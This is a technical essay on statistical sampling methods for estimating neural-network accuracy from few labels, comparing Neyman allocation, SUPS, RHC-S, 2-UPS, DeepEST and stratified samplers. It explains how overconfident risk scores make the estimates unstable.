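*On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) gives a version of the square-root rule for dividing a fixed number of observations between groups of a population. The variance of the estimate is smallest when each group's share is proportional to its size times the standard deviation within it. For failures, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). In the example, Neyman's rule would send 17.9% of the labels to the flagged group, compared with 18.7% under the square-root rule. The two differ because Neyman fixes the number of observations in each group in advance, whereas here the group of each draw is random.

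Neyman applied this to a survey of the Polish working class, in which some districts had many workers and others hardly any. He thought it would be unreasonable to sample the same percentage of districts from an area where 60% of people were workers as from one where 5% were. But he advised against always leaving out the second area, because it could contain as many workers in total as the first, and their families could live quite differently. The unflagged group poses the same problem because its failure rate is very low but it contains half of all the failures.

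He also warned that a wrong adjustment can give a larger variance than sampling every group in proportion to its size. He thought proportional sampling was generally best when the surveyor has no reliable information about the variation within groups.

Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, derived the corresponding rule for testing classifiers. They used the normalised estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights. With R for the failure rate, the best selection probability for ordinary right-or-wrong accuracy is proportional to

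√( (1 − 2R)p + R² ).

For an accurate network this is close to √p, and in the example it takes 18.5% of the draws from the flagged group. The two rules differ mainly when p is near 0. The plain square-root rule never picks an input with p = 0, while this one can, because of the R² term. With a failure rate of 1%, an input certain to fail is at most 99 times as likely to be drawn as one certain to be classified correctly.

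Neither p nor R is known before testing, so Sawade and colleagues approximated p with 1 minus the classifier's confidence, the simplest of the risk scores, and R with the average of that score over the pool. They tested the method on a spam filter and on classifiers that distinguish handwritten 4s from 9s. These were all logistic regression models, which are simpler than neural networks, and their error rates were between 2% and 3%. They repeated each evaluation 1,000 times. For the spam filter, 70 labels chosen by their rule gave about as accurate an estimate as 200 chosen at random.

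This saving is larger than the one in the example pool, and a risk score would have to identify misclassifications considerably better than the invented flags do to achieve it. The saving was calculated from the average absolute error, which gives large misses less weight than RMSE does, so it may have been different if calculated from RMSE.

The method did worse than random sampling on a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that tends to be very overconfident. The classifier made several mistakes with extreme confidence, and the sampler rarely picked them. The R² term probably didn't help much, because overconfidence also makes the estimate of R too low.

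Recent work on language models has moved back towards Neyman allocation. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first weighted each result individually, using a smaller model's uncertainty as the risk score. This did not beat random sampling, which they attribute to the weights becoming very large when the smaller model has low uncertainty about a question that is hard for the larger one. They then divided the questions into groups and used √(p(1 − p)) to allocate the labels among them, which reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% with 70 labels.

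The formula also adds a constant of 0.75 to the square root. Since √(p(1 − p)) is never more than 0.5, a question in the most uncertain group is at most 1.67 times as likely to be chosen as one in the most certain group. This is a very cautious version of the rule. Because the method is designed purely for precision, its closeness to random sampling suggests that precise estimates call for only a mild preference for uncertain questions.

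### Searching and measuring with the same predictor

DeepMind's *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) used one risk predictor both to find failures and to estimate how often they occur, so its results show how much the predictor helped with each. The paper tested neural networks that control a simulated car and a simulated humanoid. A run counts as a failure if the car hits a wall or the humanoid falls over. The tester chooses the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial pose, but the outcome also depends partly on chance.

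A typical humanoid controller fell only once in 110,000 runs, so there were too few failures to train a predictor on. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on records from earlier in the controllers' training, when the controllers failed more often. This works if the earlier versions of a controller fail in similar situations to the final version.

They show that the best strategy for finding a failure is to repeatedly test the starting condition with the highest failure probability. Repeating a test is pointless in a pool of inputs with fixed labels, so the equivalent there is to work down the list from the riskiest input. They prove the square-root rule for estimating the failure rate, and note that it would not apply if the starting conditions fully determined the outcome and the tester already knew that outcome.

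In practice, when searching for failures, they picked the riskiest of 1,000 or 10,000 random starting conditions, because the predictor could be wrong about the single riskiest one overall. The first two rows of the table give the median number of runs needed to find one failure. The last two give the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Improvement |
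|---|---|---|---|
| Find a failure, car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find a failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the failure rate, car | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

(The improvements in the first two rows are medians over five controllers, so they differ slightly from the ratio of the other two columns.)

The predictor helped greatly with both tasks, but much more with finding failures than with estimating their rate. Finding one failure only requires it to identify some dangerous starting conditions, while estimating the failure rate also requires that it not badly underestimate the risk of any others.

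Uesato and colleagues argue that the predictor must have covered all the important kinds of failure because their estimates were precise, and neglecting one kind would have made the variance much larger. A small spread between runs would be weak evidence for this, because most runs of a badly unbalanced sampler agree closely with one another. But the researchers also compared their estimates with failure rates from millions of separate random runs, which makes the argument fairly convincing for these two simulations. They did not compare the square-root rule with sampling in proportion to risk, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the square root.

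They also let the tester replace the square root with another power of the predicted risk. They suggest a power above 1/2 if the predictor overestimates risk and below 1/2 if it underestimates risk. With a well-calibrated predictor, any power between 0 and 1 does at least as well as random sampling.

### Whether the two goals conflict

The DeepEST paper by Guerriero and colleagues says that exposing failures and estimating reliability are "not contrasting objectives", citing earlier work on conventional software. In the example pool, whether they conflict depends on the share of draws given to flagged inputs.

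- From 5% to 18.7%, the claim is fully correct. Each increase finds more failures and also makes the estimate more precise.
- From 18.7% to 50%, each increase finds more failures and makes the estimate less precise, but it is still at least as good as under simple random sampling. The claim holds if random sampling is the standard of comparison.
- Above 50%, the claim is false. The tester pays for every additional failure with an estimate that is worse than a random sample would have given.

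In the middle range, a tester can find five times as many failures as with random sampling without losing precision, provided that the risk score is calibrated. But the samplers advertised as finding the most failures are likely to be in the last range.

DeepEST's results fit this pattern. Its four variants use confidence, DSA, LSA, or confidence combined with DSA as the risk score. The results below are for 200 labels on the MNIST network with 95 failures. A relative precision of 2 means half the mean squared error of simple random sampling.

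| Sampling | Failures found, on average | Relative precision |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 1.9 | 1 |
| DeepEST, combined | 11.9 | 7.9 |
| DeepEST, LSA | 22.4 | 2.5 |
| DeepEST, DSA | 30.2 | 1.3 |
| DeepEST, confidence | 44.6 | 0.8 |

Three of the four variants beat random sampling at both finding failures and estimating accuracy, which supports the claim. But across all four, the more failures a variant found, the less precise its accuracy estimates were. The same order appeared on a second MNIST network, though not on the three networks that classify photographs.

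DeepEST's confidence variant found the most failures on all five networks, but its accuracy estimates were less precise than those from random sampling on all five. The worst case was a network that classifies photographs into ten classes with 93.6% accuracy. On that network, the variant found 85 failures, compared with 12.6 for random sampling, but its mean squared error was about seven times as large. Across the four DeepEST variants and five networks, DeepEST found more failures than random sampling in all 20 comparisons but gave more precise estimates in only seven.

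Each of these precision figures comes from only 30 repetitions, which is too few to measure the effect of rare jumps. If someone ran the 95% sampler 30 times on the example pool, there would be about a one-in-five chance that no run contained an unflagged failure. The RMSE would then be about 0.5 points, and the sampler would appear more precise than random sampling, even though its true standard error is three times as large. The high precision of some variants may be partly due to this kind of luck.

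In a newer study of code models, Asgari and colleagues call finding failures and measuring accuracy "complementary but often conflicting" goals, yet report that the statistical samplers they tried did not systematically trade one for the other. This is less surprising given that 16 of the 17 networks they tested misclassified about a quarter of their inputs or more. When failures are that common, the riskiest inputs can be at most about four times as likely to fail as the average one, so a calibrated sampler can't favor them very heavily. We can therefore infer little from this result about networks that are 99% accurate.

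The other study seems to show a severe conflict. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) used the published results of 13 AI agents on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 software problems. They asked a language model to rate the difficulty of each problem, then looked up how each agent had done on the 100 it rated hardest. This found a median of 53.0 failures per agent, compared with 27.4 for random selection of the same number of problems, but the estimated success rate was off by a median of 25.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3.

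That error has a different cause from the jumps. The researchers used the unweighted share of successes among the selected problems, so the additional failures lowered the estimate. Repeating the test would not average the error away, because it is bias and not variance. Weights could not have corrected it afterwards either, because the method always takes the hardest problems first. An easy problem therefore has a selection probability π of zero, which makes its weight, 1/(Nπ), undefined.

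## How the failure-seeking samplers choose inputs and weight them

The example pool has so far used only a flag, but a real risk score is a continuous number. The published samplers convert this score into selection probabilities in different ways, which determine how far one failure can move the estimate. To compare them, suppose the risk score is 1 minus the network's confidence and takes the following values.

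| Part of the pool | Inputs | Failures | Failure rate | Risk score χ | Share of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 50 | 10% | 0.19 | 95% |
| Unflagged, fairly confident | 950 | 45 | 4.7% | 0.0047 | 4.5% |
| Unflagged, near-certain | 8,550 | 5 | 0.058% | 0.000058 | 0.5% |

The network is underconfident on the flagged inputs and overconfident on the others, which fail ten times as often as their scores imply. These errors cancel out in the average score, which equals the true failure rate of 0.01, so the network looks well calibrated overall. The flagged inputs have 95% of the total risk, which is the sum of all the scores, so a sampler that follows the score closely will behave like the aggressive sampler that sends them 95% of its draws.

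### SUPS

Simple Unequal Probability Sampling (SUPS) is the most direct way to use a risk score. The tester divides each input's score by the sum of all the scores, which gives

π = χ / Σχ,

and then makes n draws with these probabilities, allowing repeats. The estimator is Hansen-Hurwitz. Substituting π into the weight gives

weight = 1/(Nπ) = Σχ/(Nχ) = (mean χ)/χ.

A failure therefore counts for less than one if its score is above average and more than one if it is below. In the example, the weights are 0.053 for a flagged failure, 2.1 for one where the network was fairly confident and 171 for one where it was nearly certain. With 200 labels, a single failure of each kind adds 0.03, 1.1 and 85.5 percentage points, respectively, to the estimated failure rate.

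The weight has no useful upper limit, because a score can be arbitrarily close to zero. If a network gives a wrong answer with 99.9999% confidence, the score is 0.000001 and the weight is 10,000. SUPS would pick that input only once in 100 million draws. The tester will almost certainly never see the jump it would cause in the estimate, even though the estimator is unbiased only because such jumps are possible.

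A score of exactly zero is worse, because SUPS can never pick that input. This can easily happen when the score is based on confidence, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds a confidence close enough to 1 to exactly 1.

The surprise scores have a milder version of this problem. In *DeepSample*, Guerriero and colleagues rescale DSA and LSA for classification so that the lowest value in the pool becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The input with the lowest surprise then has no chance of selection, which matters little if there is only one such input. Subtracting the minimum also makes selection more uneven. Suppose the lowest DSA value is 0.20 and two other inputs have values of 0.25 and 0.75. Rescaling changes the second input's chance of being picked from 3 times the first's to 0.55/0.05 = 11 times.

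### RHC-S

SUPS can waste draws on inputs that the tester has already labelled. Avoiding repeats is difficult when selection probabilities are unequal, because removing one input changes the probabilities of all the others. One solution is rejective sampling, which *On estimators of the mean of infinite dimensional data in finite populations* (2023) lists among several designs without repeats. Rejective sampling draws n inputs with replacement and starts again if any input appears twice. With 190 of 200 draws going to 500 flagged inputs, nearly every attempt would contain a repeat, so the procedure would practically never finish.

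Rao, Hartley and Cochran proposed a simpler method in 1962, and RHC-S is named after them. It works as follows.

1. Split the pool at random into n groups of equal size. For 200 labels and 10,000 inputs, each group has 50 inputs.
2. Within each group, draw one input with probability proportional to its risk score.
3. Divide each result by the probability that the input had within its own group, add up the results and divide by N.

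Each group's result is an unbiased estimate of the number of failures in that group, so the sum is an unbiased estimate of the number in the pool. Written as a weight, with the final division by n as before, this is

weight = (mean χ in the input's group)/χ.

The only difference from SUPS is that the group's mean replaces the pool's mean. The weight still has no upper limit, but it now depends partly on which inputs happen to be in the group. A near-certain failure has a weight of about 139 if its group contains two flagged inputs and about 203 if it contains three. About 8% of groups contain none, and the weight is then only about 9.

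The sampler also has to label an unflagged input whenever a group contains no flagged ones. As a result, RHC-S uses about 13% of its labels on unflagged inputs in the example, compared with 5% for SUPS. The extra labels hardly affect the precision, because these groups contain so little of the total risk that their failures get small weights.

The exact gain follows from a short argument. The variance of a weighted draw can be written as a sum over pairs of inputs, and in RHC-S only pairs in the same group contribute. Two inputs land in the same group with probability (N/n − 1)/(N − 1). Under SUPS, every pair contributes, with a factor of 1/n in place of this probability. Dividing one by the other gives

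(N − n)/(N − 1),

which is 0.98 in the example. This is the same small saving that simple random sampling makes by ruling out repeats. Rao and colleagues were right that their estimator has a smaller variance than sampling with replacement, but in a large pool the difference is negligible.

RHC-S also requires the tester to decide how many inputs to label before starting. After labelling m of the n groups in random order, the tester can multiply the sum so far by n/m to get a running estimate. But once the tester has used all the groups, labelling more inputs requires a new split.

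In their study of code models, Asgari and colleagues tried other ways of avoiding repeats, including systematic and pivotal sampling. These methods set an input's inclusion probability to n times its share of the total risk, up to a maximum of 1. With the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, a failure whose inclusion probability is below 1 gets the same weight as under SUPS, so these methods have the same problem with near-certain failures.

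### 2-UPS

Two-stage Unequal Probability Sampling (2-UPS) first groups inputs with similar risk scores into clusters. Guerriero and colleagues use k-means, an algorithm that groups values around a chosen number of centres, and chose ten clusters after trying 6, 8, 10 and 12 on samples from MNIST. For each draw, the sampler picks a cluster with probability equal to its share of the total risk, then picks an input from that cluster uniformly at random.

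If a cluster contains N_c inputs and has a share ψ of the total risk, each of its inputs has π = ψ/N_c. The weight is therefore

weight = N_c/(Nψ) = (mean χ in the pool)/(mean χ in the cluster).

Every failure in a cluster has the same weight, whatever its own score. The cluster with the lowest mean score has the largest weight, and the tester can calculate that weight before collecting any labels.

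In the example, the fairly confident and near-certain inputs would probably share a cluster. K-means groups values by absolute distance, and these two scores differ by less than 0.005, even though one is 81 times the other. In practice, the flagged scores would span a much wider range, so the algorithm would use most of its clusters on them. If all 9,500 unflagged inputs share a cluster, their mean score is 0.00053 and each failure among them has a weight of 0.01/0.00053 = 19, as in the earlier examples.

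This is far below the 171 that SUPS can produce on the same pool. Yet Guerriero and colleagues saw many spikes with 2-UPS and described SUPS and RHC-S as more stable. They suggest that combining clusters with uneven selection pushes the sampler towards failures and makes the estimate converge more slowly. This can't be the whole explanation, because SUPS pushes towards failures at least as strongly.

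A likelier reason is that failures tend to have higher scores than other inputs in the same cluster, a difference that SUPS uses and 2-UPS ignores. In the example, 45 of the 50 unflagged failures are among the fairly confident inputs. SUPS picks those inputs more often and gives each failure among them a weight of 2.1, compared with 19 under 2-UPS. The following table shows the effect on a run of 200 labels.

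| Sampler | Unflagged failure found | How often, on average | Points added by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPS | Fairly confident | 0.43 per run | 1.1 |
| SUPS | Near-certain | Once in 1,700 runs | 85.5 |
| 2-UPS | Either kind | Once in 19 runs | 9.5 |

In the usual 30 runs, 2-UPS is likely to produce at least one 9.5-point jump, but SUPS has under a 2% chance of producing an 85-point jump. Without that jump, the SUPS estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and SUPS would look as precise as simple random sampling.

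However, the true standard error is 2.2 points for both. In this example the failure rate within the cluster is exactly proportional to the score, so the smaller weights on most failures offset the huge weights on a few. SUPS would be more precise than 2-UPS if failures were even more concentrated among the higher scores. If failures were spread evenly through the cluster, the standard error of SUPS would rise to 6.2 points, while that of 2-UPS would stay at 2.2.

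This explanation is inferred from the formulas, and the *DeepSample* experiments were not designed to test it. If this explanation is right, SUPS appears more stable than it is because some jumps in its estimates are too rare to show up in 30 runs.

### Where DeepEST comes from

DeepEST is instead based on a method for surveying people who are hard to find. *Adaptive Web Sampling* (Thompson, 2006) gives the example of people at high risk of HIV/AIDS. Researchers have no list of these people to sample from, but once they find a few, they can follow social links to others. A sample collected this way overrepresents well-connected people, so the estimator has to correct for that.

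In adaptive web sampling, the researcher starts with a random sample. At each step after that, the researcher follows a link from someone in the sample to someone new with probability d, and otherwise picks a new person at random. If no links lead to anyone new, the pick is always random. Following links explores a promising part of the population more deeply, while the random picks keep the survey from getting stuck there.

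Thompson simulated this on records of 595 people in Colorado Springs, linked by shared drug use, with d = 0.9. A second simulation used duck counts from 50 plots of a wildlife refuge, where most of the ducks were in a few places. With 20 plots to survey, the estimates were most precise when the first 13 or 14 were chosen at random and the rest adaptively. That design was 75% more efficient than a purely random sample of the same size. *Adaptive network and spatial sampling* (Thompson, 2011) describes later variants that are more likely to follow stronger links, as DeepEST does.

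### How DeepEST picks an input

A pool of photographs has no social links, so the DeepEST paper by Guerriero and colleagues builds artificial ones from the risk score. In the version restated in *DeepSample*, every labelled input is linked to every unlabelled input whose score exceeds a threshold, and to no other inputs. The strength of each link is the unlabelled input's score.

The threshold for switching on a link depends on the score. Confidence must be below 0.7, DSA must exceed the pool's mean by two standard deviations, and LSA must exceed the mean plus the *variance*. The LSA threshold is an odd choice because variance is in squared units, so multiplying all the scores by ten would change which inputs qualify.

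The tester labels the first input at random. Each later draw follows the links with probability 0.8 and is uniform over the unlabelled inputs with probability 0.2. DeepEST never picks the same input twice. The probability q that the next draw lands on a particular unlabelled input is

q = 0.8 · (strength of links to this input)/(strength of links to all unlabelled inputs) + 0.2/(number of unlabelled inputs).

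If the tester has labelled k inputs, each links to a given high-scoring input with the same strength χ, for a total of kχ. The k cancels between the numerator and denominator of the formula. The 80% part therefore picks from the unlabelled inputs above the threshold in proportion to their scores, which makes it SUPS restricted to high scores and without repeats.

DeepEST is thus much less adaptive than the method it comes from. In one of Thompson's designs, researchers follow links only from people they find inject drugs, so each result affects where they look next. In DeepEST, the links depend only on the risk scores, so finding a failure doesn't affect the next draw, although Guerriero and colleagues say that the inputs selected so far may give hints about where to find other failures. The original paper words the link rule slightly differently, but that version doesn't use the labels either.

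The sampler can also run out of high-scoring inputs. On the MNIST network with 95 failures, the number of failures that the confidence variant found had a standard deviation of only 0.68 over the 30 runs. This suggests that nearly every run labelled all the inputs with confidence below 0.7 and found the same failures among them. Under Thompson's rule, all further draws would then be uniform.

### How DeepEST weights a failure

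Because the selection probabilities change as inputs leave the pool, DeepEST makes a separate estimate at every step. The estimate at step k is

tₖ = (1/N) · (failures already found + z/q),

where z and q belong to the input drawn at that step. The failures already found are known exactly and need no weighting. The term z/q is a Hansen-Hurwitz estimate of the number of failures among the inputs that were still unlabelled. The final estimate is the average over all the steps,

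θ̂ = (z₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … + tₙ)/n,

where z₁ is the result of the first, random draw.

The uniform draws limit the weight. At step k, N − k + 1 inputs are still unlabelled, and each has at least its share of the 20%, so

q ≥ 0.2/(N − k + 1).

The factor by which a failure counts in its own step is 1/(Nq), and therefore

1/(Nq) ≤ (N − k + 1)/(0.2N) ≤ 5.

The cap is about 5 no matter how confident the network was. Dividing it by n, the number of labels, gives the most that one failure can add to the estimated failure rate, which is 2.5 points with 200 labels (5/200) and 10 points with 50 (5/50). Later steps also count the failure among those already found, but this adds at most 1/N, or 0.01 points, to the average.

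The cap depends only on the 20% share. With d = 0.9, as in Thompson's simulations, the cap would be 10. If every draw followed the links, there would be no cap, and the estimate would be biased because DeepEST could never pick an input below the threshold. Thompson notes that this estimator is generally unbiased only if d is less than 1.

Suppose the threshold separates the flagged inputs in the example pool from the unflagged ones. The flagged inputs then get all the draws made through links, which are 80% of the total, and 5% of the uniform draws, for about 81% of all draws. The unflagged inputs make up 95% of the pool but get only 19% of the draws, so their weight is 95%/19% = 5. The next table compares the samplers on this pool with 200 labels.

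| Sampler | Largest possible weight | One near-certain failure adds | Failures found, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 1 | 0.5 points | 2.0 | 0.70 points |
| SUPS | No ceiling | 85.5 points | 19.4 | 2.2 points |
| RHC-S | No ceiling | Depends on the group | 18.5 | 2.2 points |
| 2-UPS | Set by the lowest-risk cluster, here 19 | 9.5 points | 19.1 | 2.2 points |
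| DeepEST | About 5 | 2.5 points | 16.4 | 1.1 points |

DeepEST has half the standard error of the other failure-seeking samplers and finds only about three fewer failures. Its estimate jumps more often, since about 18% of runs include an unflagged failure, but the jumps are much smaller. DeepEST is still less precise than simple random sampling because 81% of its draws come from the flagged group, which is above the break-even point of 50%. Early jumps can also be large, since an unflagged failure at draw 10 adds 50 points to the running estimate.

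Thompson also averages the estimate over all the orders in which the same inputs could have been drawn, giving more weight to the likelier orders. DeepEST leaves out this step, called Rao-Blackwell averaging, which never increases the variance. It helped substantially in the duck survey, because the probability of reaching a plot depended heavily on which plots came before it. It would probably do little for DeepEST in a large pool, where an unflagged input has almost the same chance of selection at every step after the first, so its failure gets nearly the same weight in every order.

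### Representative and stratified samplers

*DeepSample* also includes three samplers that use extra information about the inputs mainly to make the estimate more precise.

Cross-Entropy Sampling (CES), which comes from the paper by Li and colleagues with the hospital example, looks for a sample that resembles the whole pool. It compares the outputs of the neurons in the network's last hidden layer, which the tester can compute without labels. Guerriero (2022), in *Operational Accuracy Assessment of CNN-Based Image Classifiers*, gives the procedure and its settings:

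1. Pick 30 inputs at random.
2. Form 300 random groups of five inputs from the pool.
3. Add the group that brings the sample's distribution of neuron outputs closest to the pool's, as measured by cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch between two distributions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the sample has n inputs.

With a budget of 200 inputs, CES takes 34 rounds and compares 10,200 candidate groups. Its estimate is the share of failures in the sample, so every failure has a weight of 1 and adds half a percentage point. CES therefore cannot produce large jumps in the estimate.

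CES gives every selected input a weight of 1, but it favours groups of inputs that improve the match in neuron outputs. Its accuracy estimate is therefore unbiased only if this preference is unrelated to whether an input fails. If unusual inputs are both harder to fit into a matching sample and more likely to fail, CES will overestimate accuracy, and labelling more inputs won't necessarily fix this. Asgari and colleagues left CES out of their comparison because it matches neuron outputs, whereas the other methods use a risk score.

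Stratified Simple Random Sampling (SSRS) uses the same k-means clusters as 2-UPS, but fixes the number of labels for each one in advance. It then samples at random within each cluster and combines the results according to cluster size:

θ̂ = Σ (N_c/N) · (failure rate among the labelled inputs in the cluster), summed over the clusters.

A failure's weight is its cluster's share of the pool divided by the cluster's share of the labels. Because each cluster's failure rate lies between 0 and 100%, the overall estimate does too.

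SSRS sets the number of labels by Neyman's rule. The tester does not know the standard deviation of the *results* before labelling, so SSRS substitutes the standard deviation of the risk scores. In the example, this is 0.0014 for the unflagged cluster. Suppose the flagged inputs form nine clusters in which the scores have a standard deviation of 0.03. The unflagged cluster then gets

(9,500 × 0.0014)/(9,500 × 0.0014 + 500 × 0.03) ≈ 47%

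of the labels, or about 94 out of 200. An unflagged failure has a weight of 95%/47% = 2 and adds one point. This is far better than the ten labels that the same cluster gets under 2-UPS. The substitution can still go wrong, because a cluster in which all the scores are nearly identical would get almost no labels, even if many of its inputs fail. Similar scores show only that the network is equally confident about these inputs.

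Gradient-Based Sampling (GBS) avoids the substitution by estimating each cluster's variance from the labels collected so far. A cluster with n_c labels contributes (N_c/N)² · V/n_c to the variance of the estimate, where V is the variance of the results within that cluster. One more label reduces this by roughly (N_c/N)² · V/n_c², and GBS draws the next input from the cluster where the estimated reduction is largest. Asgari and colleagues use n_c + 1 in place of n_c so that the rule also works for a cluster with no labels yet. If the variances were known, GBS would settle on Neyman's allocation, and an unflagged failure in the example would have a weight of about 1.2.

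But the variances are not known, and a cluster with no observed failures has an estimated V of zero, so GBS would estimate no benefit from labelling more of it. In the example, suppose the flagged inputs form one cluster and the unflagged inputs another, and the sampler divides its draws evenly between them until the first failure appears. There is a 95% chance that this failure is a flagged input, since flagged inputs fail 19 times as often. If it is, then once the flagged cluster has also produced a correct prediction, the sampler would assign all the remaining labels to that cluster and estimate the accuracy at about 99.5%. No later jump would correct the estimate, because the sampler would never return to the unflagged inputs.

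GBS users therefore need to keep each cluster's estimated variance above zero, for example by adding an imaginary failure to each cluster when calculating V. MCUCB, another sampler that Asgari and colleagues tested, allocates labels by an upper confidence bound on each cluster's failure rate. The bound stays high while a cluster has few labels, so MCUCB does not stop sampling from a cluster just because its first ten predictions are correct.

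## Failures that the risk score rates as safe

In the example pool, SUPS can produce an 85.5-point jump only by drawing one of the five failures on which the network was nearly certain of its answer. The size and frequency of such jumps depend on how many failures have low scores and how low those scores are.

### Calibration and overconfidence

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so when it predicts with a confidence of 0.9, it should be right about 90% of the time (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025, *h-calibration*). An overconfident model fails more often than a risk score of 1 − confidence implies.

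Neural networks tend to be overconfident, partly because of how they are trained. Training usually minimises −log(probability of the correct class), which keeps falling as that probability approaches 1, so training continues to raise the network's confidence on examples it already classifies correctly. If the network has overfitted (learned details of the training examples that don't carry over to new inputs), its confidence on new inputs can rise without a gain in accuracy. In the DeepEST paper, Guerriero and colleagues list overfitting and a biased training set as possible sources of confident failures.

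The resulting scores can be very small. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on making classifiers harder to copy, reports confidence on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For the median image, the classes the network did not choose had a total probability of 0.0000008. Suppose a network had this median risk score and the example pool's mean score of 0.01. SUPS would then take at most 0.004% of its draws from the more confident half of the pool, so fewer than one run in 100 would label even one of those 5,000 inputs. A failure at the median would have a weight of 12,500.

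Testers can also ask a language model to state its confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they stated a 34.2% chance of being right, but the true chance was 9.6%. People show the same pattern, and one explanation is that difficulty affects accuracy more than it affects confidence. A sampler that relied on these scores would pick hard questions too rarely for their actual risk and give any failures it found among them too much weight.

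Other recent studies counted confident errors directly. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested chatbots on legal cases. Wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10 made up 6.7% of all cases for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories stated a confidence above 80 out of 100 for 120 of their 167 wrong answers, or 72%. This share fell to about 50% under a revised scoring that counted fewer answers as wrong, so the original scoring had probably produced some of the apparent confident errors.

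*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that, on the narrow task of judging an author's age, the stated confidence of five of six language models was either unrelated to whether the answer was correct or tended to be higher when it was wrong. The paper also cites Xie and colleagues' explanation for overconfidence in language models, which is that training a model to imitate text tends to produce calibrated confidence, while later training that rewards preferred answers tends to make the model overconfident.

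### Inputs that resemble the wrong class, and unfamiliar pools

The surprise scores can also be low for inputs that the network misclassifies. Suppose someone writes a 4 with a closed top, and the network reads it as a 9. Its activation trace might lie at distance 1 from a training example of a 9, which is itself at distance 8 from the nearest example of any other digit. The DSA would then be low, at 1/8 = 0.125. LSA would also be low, because many other 9s lie nearby. Both scores compare the input with the class that the network predicted, so a 4 whose trace lies among the 9s is scored much as an ordinary 9 would be. Guerriero and colleagues note that distance is a poor guide when an input closely resembles training examples but has a different label.

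A third source of misleading scores is a pool that differs from the training data. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites experiments by Ovadia and colleagues in which several popular uncertainty methods became much less well calibrated on such data. It also cites an argument that medical image classifiers remain overconfident even after recalibration. Similarly, the legal chatbots became less accurate on modern statutory cases, but their average stated confidence stayed between 8.8 and 9.4 out of 10.

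The hospital using an MRI classifier developed elsewhere needs its own accuracy estimate because its data differ from the training data, but those differences also make the risk score less trustworthy.

### How often failures occur at each score

To see how well the scores separate failures from correct predictions, Guerriero and colleagues used the labels of entire test sets and fitted logistic curves to the results. A logistic curve has the form

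P(failure) = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bx)),

where x is the confidence, DSA or LSA, and a and b are fitted numbers. The larger b is in absolute size, the more steeply the probability of failure changes with the score. They did this for three networks, including one for CIFAR100, which has photographs in 100 classes.

| Data | Network's accuracy | Confidence | DSA and LSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.05% | Failures very unlikely between 0.7 and 1 | Steep curves, rising sharply above a DSA of about 0.9 or an LSA of about 300 |
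| CIFAR10 | 93.59% | Weaker separation than on MNIST | Much flatter curves |
| CIFAR100 | 70.48% | Failures common even at high confidence | Much flatter curves |

They suggest that the CIFAR100 result could be due to differences between the training and test data.

Despite the steep MNIST curve, many of the network's failures seem to occur at high confidence. DeepEST's confidence variant kept finding about 45 failures, apparently all those with confidence below 0.7, which leaves about 50 of the network's 95 failures between 0.7 and 1. Since each run labelled only 200 inputs, at least 9,800 of the 10,000 must be in this range, so about 0.5% of them fail. That rate is very low, but these inputs account for about half of the failures, much like the unflagged part of the example pool.

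A logistic curve also shows little about failure rates at the highest confidences. It has only two fitted parameters, so its shape depends mainly on where most of the failures are. It could look the same whether inputs with a confidence of 0.9999 fail once in 1,000 times or once in 100,000, although this greatly affects how often the largest jumps occur.

### Ranking and proportion

A risk score can rank inputs correctly and still be a poor choice for setting weights. Ranking is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct prediction, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for a score that ranks no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

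*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) measured this for a CIFAR10 network. The AUROC was 0.923 for confidence and 0.822 for a simple measure of distance from the predicted class. Adding the distance to a combination of confidence and a related score lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881, so combining scores doesn't always help. These results come from a single trained network, and the distance measure was cruder than DSA.

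In the example pool, the risk score has an AUROC of 0.92, almost the same as confidence had in Gogulapati's experiment. The score ranks the three groups correctly, but a flagged input scores about 3,200 times as high as a near-certain one and is only 171 times as likely to fail. The next table keeps the ranking and the 200 labels and changes only the values that the sampler uses.

| Selection proportional to | AUROC | Weight of a near-certain failure | Points it adds | Standard error |
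|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk score | 0.92 | 171 | 85.5 | 2.2 points |
| The group's true failure rate | 0.92 | 17 | 8.6 | 0.70 points |
| The square root of that rate | 0.92 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.40 points |

Squaring every risk score would also leave the AUROC at 0.92, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. But squaring would change the ratios between scores, which determine the weights, and the standard error would rise to about 115 points.

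Accuracy estimates become unstable when the scores understate the risk of some inputs much more than that of others. If every score were a tenth of the true risk, the selection probabilities would be the same as with perfect calibration, because SUPS divides each score by the sum of all the scores.

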